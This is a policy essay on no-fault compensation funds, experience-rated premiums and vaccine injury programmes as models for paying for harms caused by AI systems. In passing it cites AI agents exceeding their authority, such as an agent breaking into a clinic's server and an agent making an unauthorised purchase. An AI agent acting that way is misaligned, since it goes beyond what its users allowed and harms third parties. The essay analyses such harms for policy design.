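Most injuries are not fatal, and researchers usually have to rely on reports to count them. A rise in claims can reflect more accidents, more reporting of the same accidents, or false claims. When states introduced workers' compensation, reports of non-fatal accidents rose sharply while reports of deaths rose much less. Much of the increase was therefore probably due to changes in reporting.

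Several studies have found more reported injuries where benefits are higher. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used data on 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979 and found that this effect was smaller in larger firms. Experience rating should produce this pattern, because a large firm's premium responds to its own record. The firm therefore has more reason to keep reported injuries down, though it can do so by discouraging claims as well as by preventing injuries.

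Economists disagree about how much higher benefits increase claims. Alan Krueger's widely cited 1990 study implied that raising benefits by 10% led to about 7% more claims. Bronchetti and McInerney applied the same kind of analysis to survey data from 1977 to 2004 and found an increase of less than 1%. Benefits depend on a worker's past wages, and workers on different wages differ in how likely they are to claim, regardless of the benefit. Most of the effect disappeared when Bronchetti and McInerney controlled for past wages more flexibly.

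Texas allowed a cleaner test when it raised its maximum weekly benefit from $540 to $674 in October 2006. This increased benefits for higher earners but not for workers whose benefits were below the old limit. Cabral and Dillender compared the two groups before and after the change. The number of claims did not rise, but the higher earners stayed on benefits 11% longer, or about two weeks, and their medical costs rose by about 10%. The larger benefits seem to have lengthened recovery without making injuries more frequent.

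Employers respond to premiums too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, studied California firms that had just grown large enough for experience rating. In the first year, their claims relative to payroll fell 17% more than those of similar firms without a rating, and the difference lasted through the three years of the study. By the third year, firms whose rating had gone from better than average to worse than average had reduced their claims 8% more than other rated firms. A firm gets a bad rating after a period of high claims, which would probably have fallen anyway, so the researchers counted claims only after the years that determined the rating.

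These results are encouraging, but the researchers work for the bureau that runs California's rating system, and they counted claims, which an employer can reduce without making anyone safer. A study in British Columbia, reported on the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* page, found that under-claiming of work injuries was common, though workers have reasons of their own not to claim. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, found evidence that American firms evade premiums by listing workers under safer jobs than the ones they do. NCCI counts only 30% of the cost of claims that involve medical treatment but no lost wages, so that employers have less reason to pay these bills themselves to avoid a claim.

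### Diseases that take decades

No-fault compensation removes disputes over carelessness but not over causation. The worker in Mississippi can point to the press as the cause of the injury. A retired worker with lung disease may have had five employers, smoked for twenty years and lived beside a busy road, but must still show that the disease came from a particular job. Investigators traced one outbreak to butter flavouring at a popcorn factory in Missouri because several former employees had the same very rare lung disease. If the flavouring had instead caused a few extra cases of ordinary asthma, probably nobody would have noticed.

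Mental illness raises the same problem. According to *The Effects of Changes in Benefit Generosity*, state schemes have traditionally offered little for it, partly because it is hard to attribute years of accumulated trauma to one incident at work. Texas and several other states have since widened their coverage. The Texas reforms cover post-traumatic stress disorder in first responders, whose exposure to trauma is at least easy to document.

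Premiums also fail to reflect the danger of diseases that develop slowly. A rating based on three years of claims cannot capture an exposure that will make people ill in twenty years. Even an employer that knew it would have to pay $100,000 in twenty years would need to set aside only about $38,000 today at 5% interest, and the managers responsible may have left long before then. In Viscusi's main example, asbestos, firms became liable decades after the exposure. Many did not know how dangerous the material was, and none could have foreseen the change in legal doctrine that made them pay. He concludes that liability gives firms an incentive to prevent sudden accidents but not diseases they do not anticipate.

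### Which AI harms an insurer could price

Workers' compensation shows that a no-fault scheme can preserve incentives if accidents are frequent enough to form a record, victims can trace them to whoever pays the premium, and the premium responds to that record. Such a scheme could even reward the alignment research that courts cannot assess, because the insurer would only have to count accidents. In the earlier example, $1 million of research cut expected harm from $4 million to $2.5 million. If that harm came each year as 4,000 accidents costing $1,000 each, the research would reduce them to 2,500. With a Z of 0.8, the developer's premium would eventually fall by $1.2 million a year, enough to cover the research. With a Z of 0.2, the saving would be $300,000, and under a flat levy it would be nothing.

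Collisions involving self-driving cars meet all three conditions. They happen regularly, the car records them, and insurers have long experience of what injuries and repairs cost. Routine mistakes by business agents, such as duplicate payments, wrong orders and deleted files, probably meet them too, because the customer notices the loss and knows whose agent caused it. Large developers run so many tasks that a high Z would be reasonable for harms like these. But their models change quickly, so a rating based on accidents from two to four years ago would mostly reflect models they had already retired.

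Premiums that follow the accident record suit break-ins like the one at the clinic less well than workplace injuries. An injured worker knows about the injury and who the employer is, while Services Australia learned of its intruder only when OpenAI wrote to it. A developer that searched its logs and reported what it found would pay higher premiums than one that did not look. With a maximum like the one in NCCI's example, the clinic's $2 million loss would also count as only $250,000 in the developer's record. As in the coal mines, victims control some of the risk, since a clinic that expects the insurer to cover its losses has less reason to update its server or restore it quickly.

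The clinic also differs from an employee in what it gets from the bargain. Workers knew something about the dangers of their jobs and could ask for higher pay. Some lost wages when the laws came in, but they gained insurance that many of them had been unable to buy. The clinic has no contract with the developer, so the benefits would be its only compensation for giving up the right to sue.

Harms that build up slowly resemble occupational disease. If someone's mental health declines over a year of conversations with a chatbot, the family may have a complete transcript, a better record of exposure than most asbestos victims had. But the family would still have to separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of illness, drugs, work and everything else in the person's life.

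Rare disasters leave no useful record. In the original form of the economic example, the $4 million of expected harm was a 4% chance of losing $100 million. A developer that skipped the research would have a clean record 96% of the time, and one that did it 97.5% of the time, so experience rating could hardly distinguish them. An insurer could instead inspect developers, as coal mine insurers did when they lowered premiums for safer mines. But the inspector would have to judge whether the alignment research worked, which courts find hard to do.

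## Vaccine injury funds: a flat tax and a bar on lawsuits

Under workers' compensation, an employer with more accidents usually pays more for insurance. Vaccine manufacturers pay a tax into the American fund for vaccine injuries regardless of their safety records, and the law that created the fund also protects them from most lawsuits. AI developers might want to cite Congress's reasons for this arrangement.

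### Why Congress acted in 1986

The crisis centred on DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Sensational television programmes about injured children helped to set off a surge of lawsuits, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Parents brought nine suits against DTP's makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When it had production problems in 1984, there were shortages. The economist Richard Manning later compared DTP's price with that of DT, which lacks the whooping cough component and had attracted few lawsuits. He attributed most of the rise in DTP's price to liability.

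Many of the lawsuits were probably wrong about the cause. The old DTP vaccine did cause fevers and short seizures, but later research did not establish that it caused lasting brain damage. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose epilepsy and brain damage had begun soon after vaccination, and in 11 of them found a genetic mutation that could explain the illness. In the economic model, damages that exceed the harm a product causes can drive a worthwhile product off the market, and this nearly happened with DTP.

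Vaccines also have large external benefits. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine, and the baby's parents pay the manufacturer nothing for that. States require many of these vaccines for school, so a family whose child suffers a rare injury has taken a risk partly for other people's sake. That is a reason for the public to compensate the family, even if compensation doesn't deter anyone from causing harm.

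### A claim from petition to payment

Suppose a teacher gets a flu shot and 20 days later her legs become weak. Doctors diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Before she can sue the manufacturer or the nurse for more than $1,000, she must file a petition with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program within three years of her first symptom. The petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the manufacturer takes no part. Government medical staff review her records and Justice Department lawyers argue the government's side, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains.

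Her claim depends first on the Vaccine Injury Table, a regulation that lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and sets the period within which the symptoms of each must begin. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu shot, that period is 3 to 42 days. The teacher's symptoms began within it, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused her illness. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else probably caused the illness.

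If her symptoms had begun on day 60, she would have to prove causation herself by presenting a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the illness, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and a plausible interval between the vaccination and her symptoms.

One of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges, decides the case without a jury. If the teacher wins, the fund pays her medical costs and lost earnings. The statute limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, sets the same sum for a death, and allows no punitive damages. Congress chose the $250,000 figure in 1986 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which has since removed about two-thirds of its value.

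The fund also pays her lawyer, even if she loses, as long as she brought the claim in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The lawyer cannot charge her anything more. This solves the clinic's problem under negligence, where suing would have cost $600,000 for a claim worth $432,000.

The teacher can still sue in the ordinary courts if she rejects the special master's decision, or if 240 days pass without a decision and she withdraws. If she accepts the decision, she gives up the right to sue.

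### Half the claims succeed, slowly

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the scheme. Of the 26,670 petitions decided by then, 13,310 led to compensation and 13,360 did not. Claimants had received about $5 billion and lawyers another $650 million.

KFF puts the success rate of claims at 28% for the fiscal years 2006 to 2015, when the court dismissed thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, and at 77% for the ten years after that. Many of the newer claims concern shoulder injuries, which the government added to the table in 2017 and which mostly come from putting the needle in the wrong place. These injuries cost less to compensate, and HRSA's figures imply that the average award fell from about $860,000 in 2011 to $138,000 in 2025. Over the ten years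 to 2025, the lawyers' share of the money rose from 9% to 31%, which is high given that Congress meant the scheme to be simpler than a lawsuit.

A petition takes two to three years on average. At the end of September 2025, more than 3,400 were waiting, or about 425 for each special master. The special masters resolved about 1,300 that year, roughly as many as were filed, so the backlog was not shrinking. Filings rose by 62% in a decade, but the statute still allows only eight special masters.

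Most successful claimants never find out officially whether a vaccine injured them. Among petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that led to payment, the government conceded 36%, the court ruled for the claimant in 5%, and the two sides settled the rest without a finding on causation. Few vaccinations lead to compensation. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years and 11,050 people received awards, or about two per million doses (the agency reports one in its summary).

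The trust fund is not currently short of money. It held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and had earned more that year from interest ($169 million) than from the vaccine tax ($131 million).

### The fight over the table

The table is valuable because it carries a presumption of causation, and the health secretary can change it by regulation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary since 2025 and a longstanding critic of vaccines, calls the scheme corrupt and wants it to cover more injuries. STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026) reports that he has removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the scheme. The commission must have at least 90 days to review any proposed change to the table, and the public must have 180 days to comment. Opponents can also challenge a change in court.

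Kennedy has argued for covering autism, although no credible evidence links it to vaccines. The trust fund could pay about 34,000 claims at the average award for 2025, but well over a million American children have an autism diagnosis. KFF reports fears that such an addition could bankrupt the scheme.

In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, better monitoring, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). More reports could help researchers find real injuries. But a report shows only that someone became ill after a vaccination, and paying for reports will increase their number even if vaccines have not become more dangerous.

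The U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026), a bill from Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee, would end vaccine manufacturers' protection from lawsuits. Paul Gosar, also a Republican, has introduced a version in the House with 28 co-sponsors. Public health experts warn that this could severely reduce vaccine production, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). An earlier bill, which never advanced, would have kept the protection but added special masters, raised the caps and linked them to inflation.

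### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in 1992. She began having seizures within a day and has been disabled ever since. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, one month after the government removed her condition from the table. They therefore had to prove that the vaccine caused her injuries, and in 2002 a special master ruled that they had not done so. Her parents rejected the decision and sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company should have developed a safer vaccine.

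The 1986 Act protects a manufacturer from liability for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a side effect counts as unavoidable if a different design would have prevented it. It held, six to two, that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

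Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that somebody can always imagine a different vaccine without the side effect, so on the parents' reading no side effect would ever be unavoidable. He also relied on the fact that the Act expressly keeps claims over bad manufacture and inadequate warnings (Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC*) but does not mention design. The court described the Act as a bargain in which manufacturers pay for the fund in return for avoiding lawsuits. Taxing them while leaving them open to design claims "would hardly coax them back into the market", according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) syllabus. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed, giving weight to the health department's view that design suits could threaten vaccine supply (SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*).

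Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought "unavoidable" should have its ordinary meaning, which would let a family sue if a safer and equally effective design had been available. Her argument about incentives matters most for AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether a better one is possible. Many vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition gives manufacturers little reason to improve a product that already sells. She argued that without lawsuits over design, nobody would make sure manufacturers kept up with the science.

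Scalia answered that Congress had given this job to federal agencies, which monitor side effects and promote better vaccines. Whether they do it well is a factual question, and the Act applies either way.

Under the U.S. Code (2008), a manufacturer that followed the FDA's rules is presumed to have given proper warnings. It loses that presumption if it wrongfully withheld safety information from the government, or if the claimant has clear and convincing evidence that the manufacturer failed to take due care.

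### What the tax does to a manufacturer's incentives

The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so it is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Official summaries, however, often describe it as 75 cents a dose.

Suppose a company sells 10 million flu shots a year, and injuries from them lead to 20 awards, each costing the fund $200,000 including legal fees. A redesign costing $1 million a year would halve the injuries and save the fund $2 million a year. But the company pays $7.5 million in tax with or without the redesign, so it would spend $1 million and save nothing. The flat tax is equivalent to setting Z to zero in the premium formula for workers' compensation.

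Congress originally tied the tax somewhat more closely to risk. Until 1997 it was $4.56 on a dose of DTP but only 6 cents on a dose of DT. But every DTP maker paid the same rate, so a version with fewer side effects would still have been taxed at $4.56.

Charging each company according to its own injury record would be possible for flu vaccines, which account for most of the recent claims. But it would work badly for shoulder injuries, because the person giving the injection can most easily prevent them. That person is also protected from lawsuits and doesn't pay the tax.

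Manufacturers do have other reasons to be careful. They cannot sell a vaccine without a licence from the FDA, which reviews the clinical trials and can revoke the licence. They also depend on a recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the federal government buys about half of all childhood vaccines. A company that loses the confidence of these agencies loses most of its market. Reputation among doctors probably matters less. HRSA groups its figures by type of vaccine to keep each manufacturer's sales confidential, so doctors cannot use them to tell whether one company's flu shot injures more people than another's.

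The record since 1986 suggests that regulators can replace some of the pressure from lawsuits. The whooping cough vaccine that American infants receive today causes fewer fevers and seizures than the one in the Bruesewitz case, though its protection fades sooner. The oral polio vaccine paralysed eight to ten Americans a year until 2000, when the CDC moved the country to an injected version that cannot cause polio. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, left the market in 1999, little more than a year after its approval, because a reporting system set up under the 1986 Act had picked up cases of blocked bowels in infants. Trials of later vaccines against the same virus each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, enough to look for that injury.

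However, Sotomayor could cite the delay in licensing a newer type of whooping cough vaccine. Japan had used it since 1981, but the FDA did not license one for American infants until 1996. The bar on lawsuits covered only the second half of that period, so it is hard to say that lawsuits would have brought the vaccine sooner.

The evidence on innovation is better. In 2004 the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made particular vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 liability shield. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold, but she found little sign of more early-stage research. Competition has recovered more slowly. For decades Merck was the only supplier of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the United States, until the FDA approved a rival in 2022.

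### The countermeasures programme: a shield with little compensation

A different law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, covers vaccines for emergencies. It protects the makers of products that the health secretary names in an emergency declaration, including COVID-19 vaccines until the end of 2029. Congress feared that companies would otherwise refuse to make these products. While a declaration lasts, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program is generally the injured person's only remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). The main exception is for wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove.

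| | Routine vaccines | Pandemic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master | Health department staff |
| Time limit | Three years from first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Presumption of causation | For injuries on the table | None for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Lawyers' fees | Fund pays, usually even if the claim fails | Claimant pays |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
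| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual vote of Congress |
| Share of decided claims found eligible | 50% | 2% |

By 1 June 2026, staff had decided 8,004 of the 14,760 claims filed and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 people had received money. For COVID-19 products, the programme had decided 7,407 claims and paid 60.

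A low success rate doesn't prove that the programme turns away people with real injuries, because anyone can blame a vaccine for an illness that would have happened anyway. But nearly three-quarters of the failed claims were denied because the claimant missed the deadline or did not send the required medical records, and a lawyer could have helped with both. Staff reviewed the medical evidence in the remaining claims for covered products, and about 8% of those succeeded. The programme requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of a direct cause, which is more than a court would require and is especially hard to find for a new vaccine.

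Payments are usually small because the programme covers only costs that insurance and other sources do not. KFF counted 81 payments, about three-quarters of them under $10,000. Three people together received about $10 million of the total of just over $13 million. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to one person with Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The division is arbitrary, as shoulder injuries show. If a pharmacist gives somebody a flu shot in one arm and a COVID-19 shot in the other, and injures both shoulders by placing the needles badly, the person can use the table for the flu shot injury but has to meet the stricter standard for the COVID-19 shot injury.

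### Whether AI developers should get the same bargain

Judging by the two vaccine schemes, a bar on lawsuits is defensible if liability is driving out a product the public needs, an agency examines the product before release and can withdraw it, injured people can actually get compensation, and a company that hides a danger loses its protection. The fund for routine vaccines meets these conditions fairly well, apart from the delays. The countermeasures programme does not meet the compensation condition. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would shield some AI developers if they published the required documents, but it provides no fund.

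AI developers can argue, much as vaccine makers did, that their products benefit people other than their users, but there is little evidence yet that lawsuits are driving AI companies out of the market. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations with under-18s in late 2025 after several families had sued. This was a partial withdrawal and arguably the right response. So far, nothing has happened in AI comparable to the DTP vaccine market's loss of two of its three makers.

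The lack of licensing is a more serious problem. Developers don't need approval from any American agency before releasing a model. If a law barred lawsuits and charged a flat levy, the developer in the economic example would save nothing by spending $3 million on standard precautions, which reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. A regulator could require those precautions, but it would find the $1 million of alignment research about as hard to assess as a court does.

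Copying the exceptions in the 1986 Act would not help much either. They allow lawsuits against a vaccine maker over a contaminated batch or a missing warning, but manufacturing defects are rare in AI and warnings do little for third parties. Without design claims, a third party would have almost no claim left.

An injury table for AI would be easy to write for some harms and perhaps impossible for others. Researchers can find out whether a vaccine causes Guillain-Barré syndrome by comparing millions of vaccinated and unvaccinated people over years in which the vaccine barely changes. A developer may replace its model several times before a similar study of chatbots and suicide is complete. Break-ins don't need such a study, because a log can record which agent entered a server and what it did there, but claimants would usually have to get that log from the developer.

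The case for public compensation also differs, because the teacher and the people around her received some protection against flu in exchange for her risk, while the clinic's patient may have received nothing from the agent. A fund modelled on the one for routine vaccines would pay the patient's medical bills, lost earnings and legal fees. It would pay nothing towards the clinic's $2 million, because it would compensate injured people, not businesses. The developer would not be a party to the patient's claim, so it would not have to explain why its agent broke in.

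## What a no-fault fund for AI harms would look like

A legislature could design an AI fund quite differently from the vaccine programme. It would have to decide which harms the fund covers, how a claimant shows that an AI system caused them, how much to pay, who pays in, whether victims can still sue, and whether the fund can recover its money from a careless developer.

Detailed proposals for such a fund seem to be rare, and most come from researchers. The American bills of 2025 and 2026 described earlier rely on lawsuits or on legal protection from them.

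### Which harms count

*Rethinking compensation in light of the development of AI* (Vellinga, 2024) proposes a European fund for deaths, physical injuries and recognised mental injuries caused by AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Claims for property damage and financial loss would stay with the courts, partly because disputes about property would slow the fund down. The limit to high-risk systems would also exclude some physical injuries. An agent that collects market data is probably not high-risk, so a patient injured by one would get nothing from the fund.

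*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) focuses more on financial losses. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests fixed compensation for losses such as unauthorised transactions and business disruption, beginning with a trial in a narrow field. A pilot for financial agents could cover unauthorised payments above a minimum amount, which would presumably exclude the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on eggs in February 2025 without a journalist's permission. Unauthorised payments are a sensible place to start because they leave a record and the size of the loss is clear, but the pilot would teach the fund's managers little about injuries.

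Since 1974, a state scheme in New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault. One Act covers people hurt on the road, at home, in hospital or at work (Miller, *No-Fault in New Zealand*), and the scheme also covers temporary visitors (Community Law, *Overview of the ACC scheme*). A claim for an injury caused by an AI system is much like any other, so the scheme doesn't need to define AI.

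New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* covers personal injury, not business losses. It covers mental injury without a physical injury only in limited circumstances, such as after certain sexual offences. Someone whose mental health declined over months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

### Showing that an AI system was the cause

Haykel argues that a no-fault fund need only verify that the harm occurred and belongs to a covered category. For AI, verifying the category can be difficult. The clinic's logs may show a break-in without showing whether the intruder was an AI agent or a human criminal, or whose agent it was. Even New Zealand's scheme cannot always avoid questions about causes. Patients injured by medical treatment have to satisfy several legal tests before it covers them, according to *ACC and treatment injuries*, an article in the New Zealand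 Medical Journal.

In 2019, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies made two suggestions that would help the patient. The first was that wherever the law requires insurance for a technology, a fund should pay for damage caused by systems that are uninsured or can't be identified. European motor funds already do this for victims of hit-and-run drivers. The second was that governments could compensate people seriously injured by cybercrime through public schemes, as they do victims of violent crime. The patient would then have to show that hacking caused the injury, but not who or what did the hacking.

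The cybercrime scheme would apply only if the hacking was a crime, and an agent's break-in may not be one, because nobody intended it. New Zealand compensates mental injury from the listed offences whether or not the offender was capable of forming criminal intent. A cybercrime fund could adopt the same rule for AI agents.

The expert group otherwise saw no need for new funds, provided that liability law worked properly. Its conclusion is weaker now that the EU has withdrawn the directive that would have made fault easier to prove.

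### How much to pay

Vellinga wants the fund to compensate injured people in full. A published list of injuries would speed up decisions, and one assessor would decide simple claims while three would decide complicated ones. New Zealand's scheme is less generous. It pays for treatment and 80% of lost earnings, up to a maximum, and gives lump sums for permanent impairment but nothing for pain itself.

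A fund would have good reason to pay the patient in full, because the patient could not have prevented the break-in. The clinic could have kept better backups, so a fund that covered businesses might pay only 80% of their losses to leave them a reason to keep good backups.

The fund's managers need to know how many claims to expect in order to set payments and levies, and Haykel considers the lack of such data a critical obstacle. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), raised the same objection to compulsory no-fault insurance for robots, and added that robots operate across borders, beyond the reach of any one jurisdiction's insurance rules. Haykel proposes a federal programme for reporting AI incidents, but it would take years to produce useful figures. Until then, the managers would have to guess the first levies and correct them later.

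### Who pays in

Vellinga would charge the companies that must ensure high-risk systems comply with the AI Act, because they have the most control over the risk. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, would use public money, but only for harm from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some legal requirements relaxed. Tran reasons that a state that designs and supervises these tests helps to create the risk, and that small companies in poorer countries could not afford to bear it alone. This argument is fair for sandboxes, but it would not justify public payment for harm from a product that a company releases on its own initiative.

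The simplest industry levy divides the fund's costs by market share. A developer with 25% of the market pays 25 cents of every dollar of harm its own agents cause, and its competitors pay the other 75 cents. The developer saves only 25 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, so it buys a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents more than four dollars of harm. For a developer with market share s, the threshold is 1/s dollars of harm.

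In the economic example, the standard precautions cost $3 million and prevent $6 million of harm, but they save this developer only $1.5 million, so it does not take them. The alignment research costs $1 million and would save it only $375,000. The developer would take the standard precautions only if it had more than half the market, and would add the research only if it had more than two-thirds, so small developers have the least reason to be careful.

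A market-share levy has a better effect on how much developers sell, because each additional task raises the developer's bill. But the bill reflects the industry's average harm per task. If two developers of equal size cause $3 and $1 of harm per thousand tasks, each pays $2 per thousand tasks, so the more dangerous one charges its customers too little and the safer one charges too much. If membership were voluntary, the safer developer would have a reason to leave, as Haykel warns, so the law would have to make membership compulsory.

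Experience rating corrects part of this. If the fund gives a developer's own record a weight of Z and allocates the rest by market share, s, the developer bears Z + (1 − Z)s of each dollar of harm it causes. With a Z of 0.6 and a quarter of the market, it bears 70 cents. The standard precautions now save it $4.2 million and the research $1.05 million, so it pays for both, though the research saves barely more than it costs. As in workers' compensation, experience rating works only for harms frequent enough to form a record.

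New Zealand's no-fault scheme has tied employers' levies to their injury claims, with discouraging results. According to the scheme's *Experience Rating* page, a large employer's claims record can halve or double its work-injury levy. Small firms could get a 10% discount. In 2024 the corporation that runs the scheme admitted in *No claims discount and experience rating subsidy* that neither programme had reduced injuries as it had hoped. It ended the small-firm discount in April 2026.

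The study of California firms, by contrast, found that claims fell once experience rating applied. New Zealand's small-firm discount was a poor test of experience rating because 93% of participating businesses received it. The result for large employers is harder to dismiss, but the corporation reported only its overall results and did not compare rated firms with similar unrated ones.

### Whether victims can still sue

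New Zealanders whose injuries the scheme covers cannot sue for compensation. According to vLex's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*, the bar applies even if the conduct that injured them took place abroad, though they can still seek exemplary (punitive) damages. The bar refers to courts in New Zealand, so they may be able to sue elsewhere. But in the English case *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, a maker of hip implants argued that the bar also defeated claims in England.

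New Zealand funds its no-fault accident scheme through general taxes and levies on employers, workers and vehicles, but has no levy on AI developers. A Californian developer whose agent injures someone in Auckland therefore pays none of the cost, unless the victim can sue abroad or win exemplary damages. A market-share levy would make the developer pay at least something.

No-fault motor insurance provides some evidence of what happens when the law restricts lawsuits. Haykel counts 12 American states that use it. An injured driver claims medical bills and lost wages from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. Careless drivers therefore avoid paying for many of the injuries they cause.

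Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance leads to more deaths. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss (2001) compared death rates across US states from 1982 to 1994, allowing for the possibility that accident rates had influenced which states chose no-fault. They found more fatal accidents under no-fault. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) followed states from 1970 to 1998 as their laws changed and estimated that no-fault raised deaths by several percent. But David Loughran (2001), at the research organisation RAND, found no significant effect on fatal accidents when he compared states that had adopted no-fault in the 1970s with the rest.

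The studies disagree partly because they adjust in different ways for differences between states in roads, drinking habits and policing. Deaths are also an awkward measure, because families in no-fault states can usually still sue over a death. Any increase in deaths would have to come from drivers who became less careful in general because they no longer expected to pay for minor injuries. The evidence suggests a small increase at most.

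The effect on AI developers could be larger. Whatever the insurance rules, a reckless driver may die in the crash or lose their licence. A developer's staff are in no physical danger when an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers, and the developer doesn't need a licence that an American agency could withdraw.

### Paying first and recovering later

A fund can pay victims promptly and still pursue whoever was responsible. Haykel gives the example of the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays when the polluter cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

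Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer pays for injuries and for damage to other people's property. The victim does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless, though the victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone legally responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer. To recover from the manufacturer for a defect, the insurer still has to prove it, but an insurer can afford engineers and can wait several years for the result.

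Courts have had few chances to apply the British rule. It would also be harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent running on a clinic's server has no equivalent of the number plate used to trace a car's insurer. A legislature would have to require deployers to insure their agents and create a way to trace an agent to its deployer.

In the example, suppose the fund charges by market share but can recover everything it paid from a developer that omitted the standard precautions. Suppose also that it wins half of these claims. The table compares the developer's expected costs under the three designs, excluding its share of the cost of harm that competitors cause.

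| Precautions | Levy by market share only | Levy based 60% on own record | Levy by market share, with recovery for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$2.5m** | $7m | $6.25m |
| Standard | $4m | $5.8m | **$4m** |
| Standard plus alignment research | $4.63m | **$5.75m** | $4.63m |
| Heavy | $7.5m | $8.4m | $7.5m |

The right of recovery is enough to make the developer take the standard precautions, even if the fund wins only slightly more than one claim in five. But like negligence, it does not lead the developer to do the research. A fund designed to encourage both could use the developer's record for frequent small harms and recovery claims for rare large ones.

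Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019) proposed that, once self-driving vehicles were common, manufacturers should pay for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not the vehicle was defective, and victims should no longer be able to sue them. Recovery claims would be largely unnecessary because the cost would already fall on the company best able to prevent the next crash. Manufacturers would have much the same reason to invest in hidden safety work as under strict liability.

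This would suit an AI agent that one company builds and runs, like the one OpenAI sent to research medical spending. It is less suitable when a deployer gives a licensed model new tools and permissions, because the developer would pay for the deployer's mistakes. The proposal also covers only bodily injury, so the clinic would need another remedy.

### Whether anybody answers for the harm

Critics of no-fault funds object that victims are compensated while the company responsible never has to account for what it did. In 2023, New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld the statutory bar on compensation under the country's no-fault scheme against a former air force employee who sought damages for assaults, as Dierick (2023) reported in *Supreme Court upholds statutory bar on compensation for abused airforce staffer*. If such a scheme can prevent a victim from suing over a deliberate assault, it can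 also prevent lawsuits over a badly tested AI agent.

Defenders of funds can reply that people can get an explanation without a lawsuit, and that lawsuits often fail to provide one because most settle. New Zealand has a Health and Disability Commissioner, separate from its compensation scheme, who investigates complaints about medical care and can publish the findings. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2006) examined complaints from injured patients there and found that more patients wanted an explanation, or changes to protect future patients, than wanted money or punishment. However, the patients could already claim compensation from the scheme, which may be why so few asked for it.

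Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Engineers may speak more openly under that arrangement, but the inspectors' report cannot by itself hold a company to account. A recovery claim does this by making the company defend its conduct and possibly pay.

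The reply therefore succeeds only if the legislature empowers the fund to demand a developer's logs and test results, publish findings that name the company, and sue. The fund should also have to publish its settlements, or a developer could pay quietly without explaining what happened. A New Zealand-style bar on injury lawsuits combined with a market-share levy would neither give the fund these powers nor require it to publish settlements.

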